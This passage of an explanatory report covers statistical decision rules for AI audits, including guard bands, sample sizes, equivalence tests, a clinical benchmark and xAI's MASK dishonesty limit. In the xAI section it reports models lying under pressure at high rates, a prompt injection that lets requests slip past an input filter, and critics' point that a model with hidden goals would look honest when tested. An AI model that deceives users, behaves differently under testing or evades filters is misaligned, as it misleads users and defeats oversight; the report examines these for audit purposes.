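In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had turned their earlier argument into a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that cheaper computing had made very long tests possible, but that the doubt had moved to the test equipment and to whatever decides if an output is correct. With an AI grader, this shift happens early. If a model fails once in a million answers and the grader wrongly reports a failure once in 10,000, a million trials will produce about 100 false alarms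 and one real failure.

None of these calculations applies to people who are trying to cause a failure. The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble future use, but attackers choose their inputs. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards, 1,000 random prompts will almost certainly miss it, while an attacker who finds it can use it every time and publish it. Even attackers who guess at random can succeed by trying many times. If the failure rate is 0.3%, the rule's upper limit after 1,000 trials without a failure, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Anyone making a claim about hostile users should therefore state how much skill and effort the system withstood, as with elicitation, rather than a failure rate per request.

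### Watching the system in use

After release, an auditor can measure deployment performance directly, but this is harder than it sounds. NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers for *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which divides monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how people interact with it, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society.

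Participants said that developers checking whether a system still works often have no agreed baseline and no threshold at which a decline should lead to action. Correct answers to compare with may arrive late, be expensive or never exist. Some effects appear only after long tracking, and gradual changes in the data are hard to detect.

User feedback is easy to collect, but participants warned that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Suppose the hospital software is right 87.5% of the time, and doctors report 20% of the bad summaries but only 2% of the good ones. About 59% of the reports would be about bad summaries, and an auditor who treated these reports as representative would put the accuracy at 41%. A random sample of 400 summaries, each checked by a doctor, would give the accuracy to within about three percentage points.

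Monitoring can remove the need for inference. If the contract requires that 90% of the summaries produced in March pass a second doctor's check, and a second doctor checks all of them, the auditor only has to count how many passed. The hospitals' real work replaces the benchmark, and the result is a recorded score. Inference is needed again if the doctors check only a sample, or if somebody uses the March figure to predict April's.

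### What the auditor needs

An auditor who has to report on deployment performance should ask for:

- a written definition that covers all six parts in the first table
- results from real use or, before release, a random sample of recent real tasks that the system attempts in its final form, with the people who will use it
- figures for the task mix, if the only evidence is a benchmark, and evidence that performance on each kind of task carries over
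- start and end dates for the claim
- a list of changes that require a new evaluation

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a method for designing assessments around an organization's own goals, which may also help with the planning.

The dates matter even if nobody changes the software. In OpenAI's data, misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though system prompt updates may explain some of that variation.

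The list of changes should include the users and their work as well as the model, its prompts and its tools. The software in the example is 92% accurate and meets the requirement if 40% of the hospitals' records are hard. If the group then opens a cancer centre and the share of hard records rises to 60%, accuracy falls to 89% and the same software no longer meets the requirement.

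## Decision rules when the quantity is uncertain

An auditor who estimates a model's capability, its performance in use or its accuracy on other questions gets a range. If a model got 181 of 200 items right and the contract requires 90% accuracy on questions of the same kind, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 85.6% to 93.8%. The true accuracy could be above or below 90%, so the parties also need a *decision rule* that specifies the verdict when the result is uncertain.

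### Four rules for the same result

The table applies four common rules to the model with 181 correct answers.

| Rule | Verdict on 181 | Scores that pass | Scores that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass if the score is at least 90% | Pass | 180 or more | 179 or fewer |
| Pass only if the whole interval is above 90% | Fail | 189 or more | 188 or fewer |
| Fail only if the whole interval is below 90% | Pass | 172 or more | 171 or fewer |
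| Pass if the interval is above 90%, fail if it is below, otherwise "undecided" | Undecided | 189 or more | 171 or fewer |

Every row uses the same log and interval, but the verdicts differ because the rules assign the *burden of proof* differently. Under the second rule, the supplier has to show that the model is good enough, and loses if the evidence is unclear. The third rule instead requires the buyer to show that the model isn't good enough. The first rule favours neither side.

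These rules are standard in metrology, the science of measurement. The International Organization of Legal Metrology's guide *Evaluation of measurement data* (OIML, 2012) calls the first three simple acceptance, guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. Its example of guarded rejection is a speeding ticket. If a police radar has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the limit is 100 km/h, police who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke the limit should issue tickets only for measured speeds of about 107 km/h or more. If drivers instead had to prove with the same confidence that they had obeyed the limit, anyone measured at more than about 94 km/h would get a ticket.

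A rule that allows "undecided" can also favour acceptance or rejection. *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service (UKAS), gives the example of a laboratory that accepts an electronic component if it has at least a 95% probability of meeting its specification, rejects it if the probability is 90% or less, and sets it aside if the probability is in between. If every accuracy was equally likely before the test, a model with 181 correct answers has a 54% probability of meeting the 90% accuracy requirement. The laboratory's rule would reject this model, and only scores of 186 and 187 would be undecided.

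The contract also has to specify what happens while the verdict is undecided. The supplier still has the burden of proof if the model stays off the market until someone does more testing, but the buyer has it if the model stays in use.

### False passes, false fails and guard bands

A *false pass* means passing a model whose true value misses the requirement, and a *false fail* means failing one whose true value meets it. Metrologists call the chance of a false pass the consumer's risk and the chance of a false fail the producer's risk, after the people each mistake usually harms.

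With a pass mark of 180, a model whose true accuracy is just below 90% would pass about 56% of the time. The parties can make false passes rarer by adding a *guard band*, a margin between the required accuracy and the score they demand.

Suppose they want a model with a true accuracy of 90% to pass at most 5% of the time. Its scores on random sets of 200 items have a standard error of 2.12 percentage points, and 5% of a bell curve is more than 1.645 standard errors above the centre. The pass mark is therefore:

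90% + 1.645 × 2.12 ≈ 93.5%, or 187 correct answers

The bell curve is only an approximation here. The exact binomial calculation gives this model a 5.7% chance of getting at least 187 right and a 3.2% chance of getting at least 188. The mark has to be 188, which is a guard band of eight items, or four percentage points. (The second rule in the first table needs 189 because a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% on each side.)

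If the parties care more about avoiding false fails, they can put the guard band on the other side. With a pass mark of 173, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would fail about 4% of the time. The next table shows how often different models would pass with each mark.

| True accuracy | Pass mark 173 | Pass mark 180 | Pass mark 188 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 32% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 87% | 63% | 12% | 0.1% |
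| 90% | 96% | 56% | 3% |
| 93% | Over 99.9% | 96% | 35% |
| 95% | Over 99.9% | 99.9% | 80% |

On a test of fixed size, raising the pass mark lets through fewer models that should fail but fails more that should pass, and lowering it does the reverse. The mark of 188 fails nearly every model with a true accuracy below 90%, but it also fails 65% of models with a true accuracy of 93%.

The size of the guard band depends on what the contract requires. If it requires accuracy on other questions of the same kind, four points is right. If it only requires an average of 90% over repeated runs of the same 200 items, the guard band shrinks to about 0.65 points, because the average of ten runs of the example model has a standard error of about 0.35 points. The smaller guard band is calculated with a multiplier of 1.83 instead of 1.645, because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how much the scores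 vary. OIML uses the same multiplier for a drug test on farm animals, where a laboratory estimated its measurement error from ten samples.

Once a contract specifies a mark of 188, applying it is arithmetic again, but the auditor has to find out whether the number in the contract already includes a margin. If a hospital group needs 86% and wrote 90% to be safe, adding another four points would protect it twice against the same risk and make it harder for the supplier to pass.

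### How many items the test needs

More items reduce both risks at once. Let p₀ be the requirement and p₁ the true accuracy of a model that the parties would want to pass. The pass mark has to be 1.645 standard errors above p₀, so that a model at the requirement passes only 5% of the time. It also has to be 0.842 standard errors below p₁, so that the good model passes 80% of the time. (Statisticians call this 80% *power*.) These two distances must add up to the gap between p₀ and p₁, which gives:

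n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

For a requirement of 90% and a model with a true accuracy of 95%, this is:

((1.645 × 0.3 + 0.842 × 0.218) / 0.05)² ≈ 184 items

A test of 200 items is therefore about right for such a model. It is far too small for a model that is only slightly better than required:

| True accuracy of the good model | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 184 |
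| 93% | About 560 |
| 92% | About 1,300 |
| 91% | About 5,400 |

A supplier can use this table before agreeing to the contract. If it expects its model to be about 92% accurate and the benchmark has 200 items, the model will probably fail a requirement to prove 90% accuracy, even if its true accuracy is above 90%. The supplier could offer to pay for more items, ask for a smaller guard band or improve the model.

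### What each mistake costs

OIML describes the choice of limits as a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of getting it wrong. No statistical principle makes 5% the right limit for false passes.

If the parties can put a cost on each mistake, they can calculate the mark. Passing a model has the lower expected cost if the probability that it meets the requirement is greater than:

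cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

The table applies this to the 200-item test, again assuming that every accuracy was equally likely beforehand.

| Cost of a false pass, compared with a false fail | Probability needed to pass | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 9% | 175 |
| Equal | 50% | 181 |
| 10 times | 91% | 186 |
| 19 times | 95% | 188 |
| 100 times | 99% | 190 |

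A mark of 188 therefore makes sense for a buyer who thinks a false pass is about 19 times as bad as a false fail. That ratio might be reasonable for software that summarizes patient records, but it would be odd for software that suggests meeting titles. The formula also treats every false pass as equally bad, even though a model with 70% accuracy would do much more harm in a hospital than one with 89.9%.

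The risk also depends on which models suppliers submit. Suppose good models have a true accuracy of 95%, bad ones have 87%, and the mark is 180. If 80% of the submitted models are good, about 3% of those that pass will be bad, but that share rises to about 33% if only 20% are good. OIML similarly notes that inspectors have fewer chances to be wrong when a factory rarely makes borderline products. A mark that works well for established suppliers may be too low once a contract attracts many weak ones.

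### What testing laboratories have to do

For laboratories that test physical products, the main rules for decisions under uncertainty are in ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for the competence of testing laboratories. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), published by ILAC, the international association of bodies that accredit laboratories, explains how to apply the standard. Unless the specification already contains a decision rule, a laboratory asked for a pass or fail verdict must agree on one with the customer, document the risk of false verdicts and name the rule in its report. ILAC expects them to agree before any measurement, because the same result can pass with one guard band and fail with another. A new organization took over ILAC's role in January 2026 and, according to UKAS (2026), reissued the guidelines in technically equivalent form.

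A guard band is optional under the guidelines. The options range from simple acceptance, where the risk of a false pass can approach 50% for a result right at the limit, to a guard band so wide that the risk is below one in a million. The guidelines also allow verdicts of "conditional pass" and "conditional fail" for results close to the limit. The model with 181 correct answers would get a conditional pass.

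The World Anti-Doping Agency calculates the guard band centrally from a maximum allowed uncertainty, with the same factor of 1.645, and every laboratory uses it regardless of its own precision. An athlete's result therefore doesn't depend on which laboratory's guard band applies. AI developers would benefit in the same way if every auditor of a given requirement had to use the same benchmark size and pass mark.

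Some customers ask laboratories to ignore uncertainty. UKAS holds that an accredited laboratory can't do this, even if the customer accepts the risk, because nobody can know how large the risk is. On a benchmark, the risk of a rule such as "pass if the score is at least 90%" depends on the number of items. A model with a true accuracy of 70% has a 15% chance of passing on ten items, where it needs at least nine right, but almost no chance of passing on 200 items, where it needs at least 180.

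UKAS allows simple acceptance with a limit on the uncertainty. For example, the parties could pass any score of at least 90% if two standard errors are no more than two percentage points. At 90% accuracy, this requires at least 900 items, so the 200-item benchmark wouldn't qualify.

Some laboratories read the guidelines differently. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) makes simple acceptance the default at the German testing company and states that measurement uncertainty "is not taken into account". The company also cites a guide for electrical testing under which, according to OIML, laboratories keep their instruments and test conditions within strict limits and treat the remaining uncertainty as negligible. This may be reasonable for a voltmeter, but it doesn't carry over to accuracy on other questions of the same kind, because controlling the prompt, settings and hardware doesn't reduce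 the uncertainty from which 200 questions happen to be in the test.

UKAS's objection doesn't apply to deterministic rules. UKAS treats a specification as a requirement for the true value of a quantity, which a measurement only estimates, but a contract that requires 180 recorded correct answers sets a requirement for the recorded count itself.

### The AusClinBench verdict

*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) shows how much can go wrong even with a sensible decision rule. It tested 28 AI models between July and October 2026 on 142 questions about the rules Australian doctors must follow, such as which medicines the government subsidizes and which vaccines it funds for whom. A program compared each answer with a key. The main score covered 137 questions, because the guidelines had no definite answer for the other five, which were counted separately.

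Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote down a decision rule on 10 July, before running any model. The rule compared the leading model's Wilson interval with a threshold of 90%. If the whole interval was below the threshold, the verdict would be that models measurably fail. If the whole interval was above it, the verdict would be that models pass. If the interval included the threshold, there would be no verdict and the benchmark would need more questions.

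In July, the leading model's interval was entirely below 90%, so the models failed. In September, Epstein added newer models and fixed several questions whose answer keys had not accepted correct answers that were worded differently. On 7 September, after seeing the new results, Epstein raised the threshold to 95%, arguing that a one-in-ten error rate is too high for decisions about subsidies, bills and vaccines.

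In the October version, GPT-6 Astra Pro led with 127 of 137 answers correct, or 92.7%, with an interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. The table shows how the new threshold changed what a score means.

| Threshold | "Models fail" | Undecided | "Models clear the bar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (July) | 116 or fewer | 117 to 130 | 131 or more |
| 95% (September) | 125 or fewer | 126 to 135 | 136 or 137 |

A score of 127 is undecided under either threshold, so the change didn't affect the verdict. It easily could have, because it turned any score from 117 to 125 from undecided into a fail. Epstein discloses this, and that a verdict of "models fail" would have kept the project going. The clinical argument for 95% may well be right, but it would have been more convincing if it had been made in July.

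With 137 questions, the new threshold is also hard to meet. A model that would get 98% of such questions right in the long run has a 24% chance of getting at least 136 of the 137 right. If its long-run accuracy is 99%, the chance is 60%.

If GPT-6 Astra Pro kept scoring 92.7%, Epstein would need about 350 questions to put the model's whole interval below 95%. Finding mistakes in the answer key could decide the result much sooner. The result would still be undecided if one of the model's 127 credited answers turned out to be wrong, but two wrong answers would lower the top of the interval to 94.9%, and models would fail.

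This is plausible because one doctor wrote all the answer keys and independent reviewers haven't yet checked them. One key was already wrong because it gave an outdated rule for how long to continue treatment after acute rheumatic fever, and 19 of the 28 models lost a point for giving the current rule. Before Epstein corrected the key, the leading model had 126 correct answers, and one more mistake would have made it fail.

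Epstein suggests that regulators could require AI models to meet a standard like this before companies build them into clinical products. Which models qualify would then depend on who has the burden of proof. None of the 28 would qualify if developers had to prove that their models reach 95%, but GPT-6 Astra Pro and GPT-6 Astra would be allowed if regulators had to prove that a model falls short, because only their intervals extend above 95%.

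### Looking again and again

Under AusClinBench's rule, testers add questions whenever the result is undecided, with no maximum. Epstein notes that checking the results repeatedly would increase the rule's error rate. A single 95% interval misses the true value 5% of the time. If testers add questions in equal batches and calculate a new interval after each batch, the chance that at least one interval misses is about 8% with two intervals and 14% with five. With no maximum, a model whose accuracy is exactly at the threshold will eventually pass or fail by chance.

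The simplest remedy is to choose the number of items in advance and look once. If the testers want to be able to stop early, they can agree on a maximum number of looks and use wider intervals. With five looks, 99% intervals keep the total chance of a miss at or below 5%, because each look adds at most 1%. The confidence sequences that auditors can use when re-grading answers also control the total chance of a miss, without a fixed number of looks. Both methods of stopping early widen the intervals, so a close decision will need more items, though the average test may still be shorter.

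Changing the threshold after seeing the results is harder to correct for, because nobody can calculate how likely the testers were to change it. Testers can avoid this problem by publishing the threshold and the decision rule before the first run. If they later have a good reason to change either one, they can apply the new rule to new items.

### Picking the best of many models

The leader on a benchmark is partly good and partly lucky. Suppose 28 models all have a true accuracy of exactly 90%, and each takes its own random test of 200 items. The best of them will score about 94% on average. The mark of 188 lets each one through only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one gets through is 60%:

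1 − (1 − 0.032)²⁸ ≈ 0.60

The chance is lower if the models all take the same test, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Either way, someone who looks only at the winner and calculates an ordinary interval will tend to overestimate the winner's true score. Something similar happens when a developer submits the best of several runs, except that here each score may belong to a different model. AusClinBench's rule has this weakness too, which makes it easier for models to reach the threshold by luck.

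Whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. If 28 suppliers have separate contracts, the risk in each is still 3%, and each buyer can use the ordinary mark. If a newspaper reports that "AI has now reached 90%" because one of the 28 passed, the relevant risk is closer to 60%.

One correction is to divide the 5% by the number of models. Each model may then pass by luck at most 0.18% of the time, which raises the passing score from 188 to 192. A better correction, if there are enough items, is to choose the winner on one set of items and test it on another. Luck on the first set doesn't affect the score on the second, so a winner with a true accuracy of 90% would reach 188 on the new items only 3% of the time.

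The number of pairs to compare grows faster than the number of models. With 28 models there are 378 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce about 19 false differences on average. Epstein used Holm's method, which ranks the pairs by strength of evidence. The strongest result must have a p-value no higher than 5% divided by 378, the next no higher than 5% divided by 377, and so on until one misses its limit. After this correction, 154 pairs still differed, but none of the pairs among the five highest-scoring models tested through the same service did. If a contract rewarded "the best model" on that benchmark, the choice among those five would be largely due to chance.

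### "No worse than" the original

Some requirements compare a model with another model instead of a fixed number. The EU's code of practice includes such comparisons, which the next section discusses. Contracts may also let a supplier replace a model with a cheaper, compressed version, such as a quantized one, as long as it is no worse than the original.

If the requirement is about the recorded scores, the auditor compares the two scores. Suppose the original got 181 of 200 items right and the compressed version got 179. The compressed version fails because its recorded score is lower.

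If the requirement is about other questions of the same kind, the auditor should compare the two versions item by item. Suppose the compressed version lost eight items that the original got right and gained six that it got wrong. The test that Kübler and colleagues use to detect a damaged model would not flag this result, because chance alone would produce a split at least this bad about 40% of the time. That doesn't show the two versions are equivalent. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about 4.1 points worse to 2.1 points better, so the compressed version could still make many more mistakes. Very small tests are also the least likely to detect a difference, so a rule that accepts the lack of a detected difference as proof of equivalence would reward suppliers for testing as little as possible.

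An *equivalence test* requires evidence that any difference is small enough to ignore. The parties first agree on a *margin*, the largest difference they are willing to ignore, and the compressed model passes only if the data rule out a larger difference. For "equivalent within two points", the whole 90% interval has to be between −2 and +2. For "no worse than", only the lower end matters, and it has to be above −2. The lower end in the example is −4.1, so there isn't enough evidence that the compressed model is good enough.

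Suppliers of compressed models rarely state a margin in advance. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 published claims that compression had made little or no difference to quality, and none stated one. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks the claim was about, so outsiders couldn't test the claims. Singh doesn't conclude that any of the claims is false, and the 16 aren't a random sample of the field.

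Public results for other compressed models show why item-by-item results are useful. Singh compared compressed models with their originals in 1,707 cases. Typically, accuracy differed by about two percentage points, but the two models got different results on 12% of the items. In 145 cases the scores were identical, but in 128 of those the models got different items right. In the most extreme of these, a geography test with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right.

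Most of these comparisons would be undecided under a three-way rule. Among compressed versions of older models, 5% were demonstrably equivalent within two points, 27% demonstrably different, and 69% undecided. Among one company's more recent releases, the figures were 17%, 6% and 78%. The newer methods change the models less, but the tests are still too small to show that the changes don't matter.

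The number of items needed depends mainly on how often the two models disagree. If they disagree on a share d of the items and the margin is m, Singh uses:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m²

In one of Singh's experiments, two methods of compressing the same model gave scores 0.58 points apart on 1,000 maths problems, but disagreed on 17.7% of them. For a margin of two points, the formula requires 2,730 problems, so 1,000 was far too few.

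Singh describes this as the number needed for an 80% chance of proving equivalence when the models are truly equal. That is correct for showing that one model is "no worse than" another, which takes one statistical test. Proving equivalence in both directions takes two, each with a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of passing both is only about 60%. To raise that to 80%, the 0.842 should be 1.282, which increases the requirement to about 3,780 items. Singh found that ten of the 11 published claims with enough information to check used test sets large enough for a two-point margin. That count may be too high for claims of equivalence in both directions.

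The formula can also be used to find the smallest margin a benchmark can support. Compressed models typically disagree with their originals on about 5% of GPQA questions. At that rate, a contract that uses the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond would need a margin of about four points to give an equally good replacement an 80% chance of passing as "no worse". Halving the margin would require four times as many questions.

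The margin should depend on what the buyer can tolerate, rather than on what the available test can support. If the original is wrong 10% of the time, a margin of five points allows a replacement that makes 50% more mistakes. Small margins can also add up. If a supplier updates a model ten times, and each time shows only that the new version is at most two points worse than the last, the final version could be 20 points worse than the original. The contract should therefore require every new version to be compared with the original.

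## Rules whose wording does not say what is being decided

The parties need a decision rule only if their threshold applies to something uncertain, and the wording of real thresholds often leaves unclear whether it does. In August 2025 xAI, the company that makes the Grok models, said it would release a model only if the model lied less than half the time on a named benchmark. Three months later it reported a rate of 0.49 for a new model. The model passes if the limit applies to the reported rate, but 0.49 is too close to the limit to decide if the limit applies to how often the model lies under pressure in general.

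### Four questions to ask about a rule

An auditor can usually work out what a threshold rule is about by asking four questions:

1. What does the condition name? "180 correct answers on the attached 200 items" names a recorded score. "90% accuracy on questions of this kind" names something that nobody has fully observed.
2. What purpose does the rule state, and does anyone have the power to use that purpose to change the result?
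3. What follows from crossing the number? A payment may fall due automatically, or an official may have to weigh the score with other evidence.
4. Who must prove what when the result is uncertain?

If the condition names a recorded score and the consequence follows automatically, the rule is deterministic, even if its purpose is to keep people safe. The purpose matters more when the condition is vague, as in "the model must score 90%", because the best clue to what the writers meant may be how they planned to use the result. Under Deming's distinction, a rule that settles a bill for finished work is probably about the record, while a rule that decides how to treat a system in future is more likely to be about the process that produced the record.

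The burden of proof makes no difference to a deterministic rule with a complete record, because nothing is left to prove.

### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's risk management framework, dated 20 August 2025, included a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" among its "risk acceptance criteria for system deployment". MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation that rewards lying, separately asks what it believes, and compares the two answers. In one question, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025).

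The condition is a rate on a particular benchmark, which suggests that the recorded score decides whether a model meets it. The stated purpose is to reduce the risk of people losing control of AI, but nothing in the framework lets anyone replace the MASK result with a direct judgement of that risk. It is less clear whether missing the limit always blocks a release. The framework requires a model to meet the limit first, but its last part allows that the benefits of a release may outweigh the risks "identified by a particular benchmark". As for proof, xAI ran the test, read the result and made the decision itself.

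The limit is therefore best read as a deterministic rule with a discretionary exception. The table shows the result of applying it to the rates xAI reported for four models in 2025, and what the result would be if the rule were about similar questions and xAI had to prove that the rate was below half. The 95% Wilson intervals treat the 1,000 questions as random draws.

| Model | Reported rate | Interval | Recorded rate below 50%? | Whole interval below 50%? |
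|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | 40% to 46% | Yes | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | 69% to 75% | No | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | 44% to 50% | Yes | Depends on rounding |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | 60% to 66% | No | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 49% | 46% to 52% | Yes | No |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 46% | 43% to 49% | Yes | Yes |

Grok 4.1's recorded scores pass in both modes. On 1,000 questions, a rounded rate of 0.49 means at most 495 lies, and the rule allows 499. But xAI would need far more evidence to claim that the reasoning mode would lie less than half the time on similar questions. If the rate stayed at 0.49, it would need about 9,600 questions for an interval that excludes 0.50. With 1,000 questions, it could prove the claim only if there were 469 lies or fewer. A regulator who had to prove that the mode would lie more than half the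 time would need 531 or more.

The result might also change on a second run. If the model averages 490 lies per run and its answers are independent, it could reach 500 in up to 27% of runs. The framework doesn't specify how many runs to make.

### Choosing the reading after the score

Grok Code Fast 1 is a clearer case. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports a rate of 71.9%, which is over the limit on any reading of the rule that counts the MASK result. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that people would use it for coding and not widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". The card mentions neither the limit nor the exception.

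That reason has some merit, since few programmers ask their coding tool to write promotional material. But the limit didn't distinguish between kinds of use, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that people could use the model for general chat. A coding agent also runs programs on its own, so it's odd to treat it as less relevant to a loss of control than a chatbot.

xAI could justify releasing Grok 4.1, which is barely under the limit, by reading the rule literally, and Grok Code Fast 1, which is far over, by appealing to the rule's purpose. A company that can choose between these readings after seeing the score can release both models.

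xAI has similar freedom in choosing the configuration. Customers could use Grok 4 Fast with or without reasoning, and only the reasoning mode was under the limit. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that an instruction to be truthful cut the rates to 21% with reasoning and 54% without. The deployed system prompt didn't include this instruction, although the framework describes using the system prompt to tell models not to deceive. If the limit covers every mode that customers can use, Grok 4 Fast failed and would have failed even with the instruction.

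The framework's other numerical limit requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, but it also doesn't specify whether this includes questions from people trying to get around the safeguards. With Grok 4.1, xAI's input filter missed 3% of restricted biology requests, and 20% when the requests also contained a prompt injection, an instruction meant to defeat the filter. The model may refuse some of the requests that get through, so its answer rate under attack could be above or below 5%.

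Critics of the MASK limit make a more basic objection that the benchmark has little to do with losing control of AI. A model that lies while playing a marketing assistant may just be following instructions, and one with hidden goals would have good reason to look honest in a test. A dishonesty rate of 49% also doesn't mean that the model was honest the other 51% of the time, because dodging a question doesn't count as lying.

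These objections concern the test's validity, so a test with 9,600 questions of the same kind wouldn't resolve them. They are good reasons to think that xAI chose a bad rule, but they don't show that Grok 4.1 broke it.

### From a number to an overall judgement

In December 2025 xAI (2025) replaced the framework but kept the limit of 1 in 2, with the same wording. The company said the new framework complied with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. That law requires large AI developers to follow the frameworks they publish, with civil penalties if they don't, so crossing the limit could now have legal consequences.

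The next result is harder to compare with the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) gives a rate of 27% on "a modified version" of MASK but doesn't describe the changes. The model passed easily if the modified test counts as MASK, but the December framework named MASK itself, and a benchmark with different items or grading is a different benchmark. xAI also released a mode in which several agents work together. It reported no MASK rate for that mode because the test's system prompts interfere with the agents' instructions, so an auditor can't tell from the card whether the mode met the limit.

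In June 2026, xAI dropped its limit on MASK, and its new framework has no other numerical threshold for releasing a model (xAI, 2026). xAI now has to determine that each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In legal terms, xAI has replaced a rule with a standard.

This decision is about risk in the world, so it needs inference. Risk is arguably the right target, because a MASK score doesn't matter in itself. However, people outside the company can't check an overall judgement the way they could check that 71.9% was more than half.

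The company still reports a version of the test. In July 2026, under a new trading name, it published SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, which gives a dishonesty rate of 0.67% and calls it "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". The company no longer counts obvious role-playing as lying, and so concedes part of the critics' argument. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026), as corrected five days after its original date, gives a rate of 1.90%.

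Rates fell from 49% to below 2%, but the grading changed as well as the models, so it's unclear how much more honest the models became. A 50% limit would also mean much less under the new grading, so a threshold has to be reconsidered whenever the scoring rule changes.

In the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI says the model scored below the June framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge of biology and chemistry, but the framework doesn't give those thresholds as numbers. An auditor with the log could confirm that the model got 67.4% on a test of virology troubleshooting, but not that this score is below the threshold.

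### "Similarly safe" in the EU's code

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission explains that the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. In that chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues allow some companies to do less if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

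A company that can demonstrate the similarity doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test the model, according to an encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the company may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety framework and model report. A false pass would therefore exclude some of the people most likely to notice the mistake.

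The condition rests partly on benchmark scores. Under the chapter's appendix on similarly safe models, the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. These benchmarks measure dangerous capabilities, so a lower score is safer. The company must also have no reason to expect that the new model could cause harm in materially different ways, or that other changes would increase the risk. The appendix gives no number for "negligible" and no method for calculating the margin.

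Suppose the reference model answers 100 of 200 questions about dangerous techniques correctly and the new model answers 106 correctly. The new model got 18 questions right that the reference model got wrong, and got 12 wrong that the reference model got right. If the models were equally capable, the split would favor the new model by at least this much about 18% of the time. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 1.5 percentage points below the reference model's score to 7.5 above it.

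| What "negligible" could mean | Verdict on the new model |
|---|---|
| A recorded increase of at most one point | Not similarly safe |
| An increase that chance could explain | Similarly safe |
| Evidence that rules out an increase of more than two points | Not similarly safe |

The reading in the middle row favours companies, especially those that use small benchmarks. The reading in the last row favours the public, and companies need large tests to satisfy it. If the two models disagree on 15% of questions, a company would need about 2,300 questions to have an 80% chance of proving that an equally capable model is no more than two points above the reference.

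The code's stated purpose supports the last reading. The Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*, includes a clause directing companies to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and reducing serious risks. It also includes the precautionary principle, for risks that can't yet be fully assessed from the available data. The company also bears the burden of proving the similarity.

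Even so, two points is an invented margin, and a regulator who wants consistent decisions should publish one for each benchmark.

### School targets in the United States

American schools had a similar problem under the No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002. Each state set yearly targets for the share of pupils who had to be proficient in reading and mathematics, rising to 100% by 2014. The targets applied to each school as a whole and to groups within it, such as pupils with disabilities and pupils from poor families. At least 95% of the pupils in each group had to take the tests.

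Many states tested nearly every pupil but still put a confidence interval around each result and let a school pass if the interval included the target. The federal education department approved state plans that did this.

The answers to the four questions conflict:

- The condition named the share of a school's own pupils who reached the proficient level, which is a recorded score.
- The purpose was to get every child to that level, but the Act also required states to define progress in a way that was "statistically valid and reliable".
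- The consequences concerned the school's future. A school that received certain federal funds and missed its targets for two years in a row had to make a plan to improve and let pupils transfer elsewhere. Further failures could lead to new staff or new management.
- The intervals put the burden of proof on the state, because a school failed only if its results were clearly below the target.

States that used intervals had a reasonable argument, because this year's pupils are only some of the children the school will teach. If next year's group is stronger, the school's results may rise even though its teaching is the same. By Deming's test, replacing the staff is an action on the process, so the question is analytic even though the data include all of this year's pupils. A parent who wants to know how many children can read this year is asking an enumerative question and needs no interval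 for the test results.

The intervals made a large difference to small groups. Suppose the target is 60%. A group of 50 pupils needs 30 proficient pupils without an interval, but only 24, or 48%, with a 95% Wilson interval. With the same interval, a group of 500 needs 279, or 55.8%. Some states used 99% intervals, which would let the group of 50 pass with 22 proficient pupils, or 44%.

Schools with small groups of pupils and diverse schools therefore gained the most. Diverse schools had more groups, and so more chances to fail by bad luck. A school with ten targets and a 90% chance of meeting each one would meet them all in only 35% of years, if the results were independent. State officials also benefited, because they had fewer failing schools to deal with. Children in small groups that really were doing badly lost out, because their schools came under less pressure to help them.

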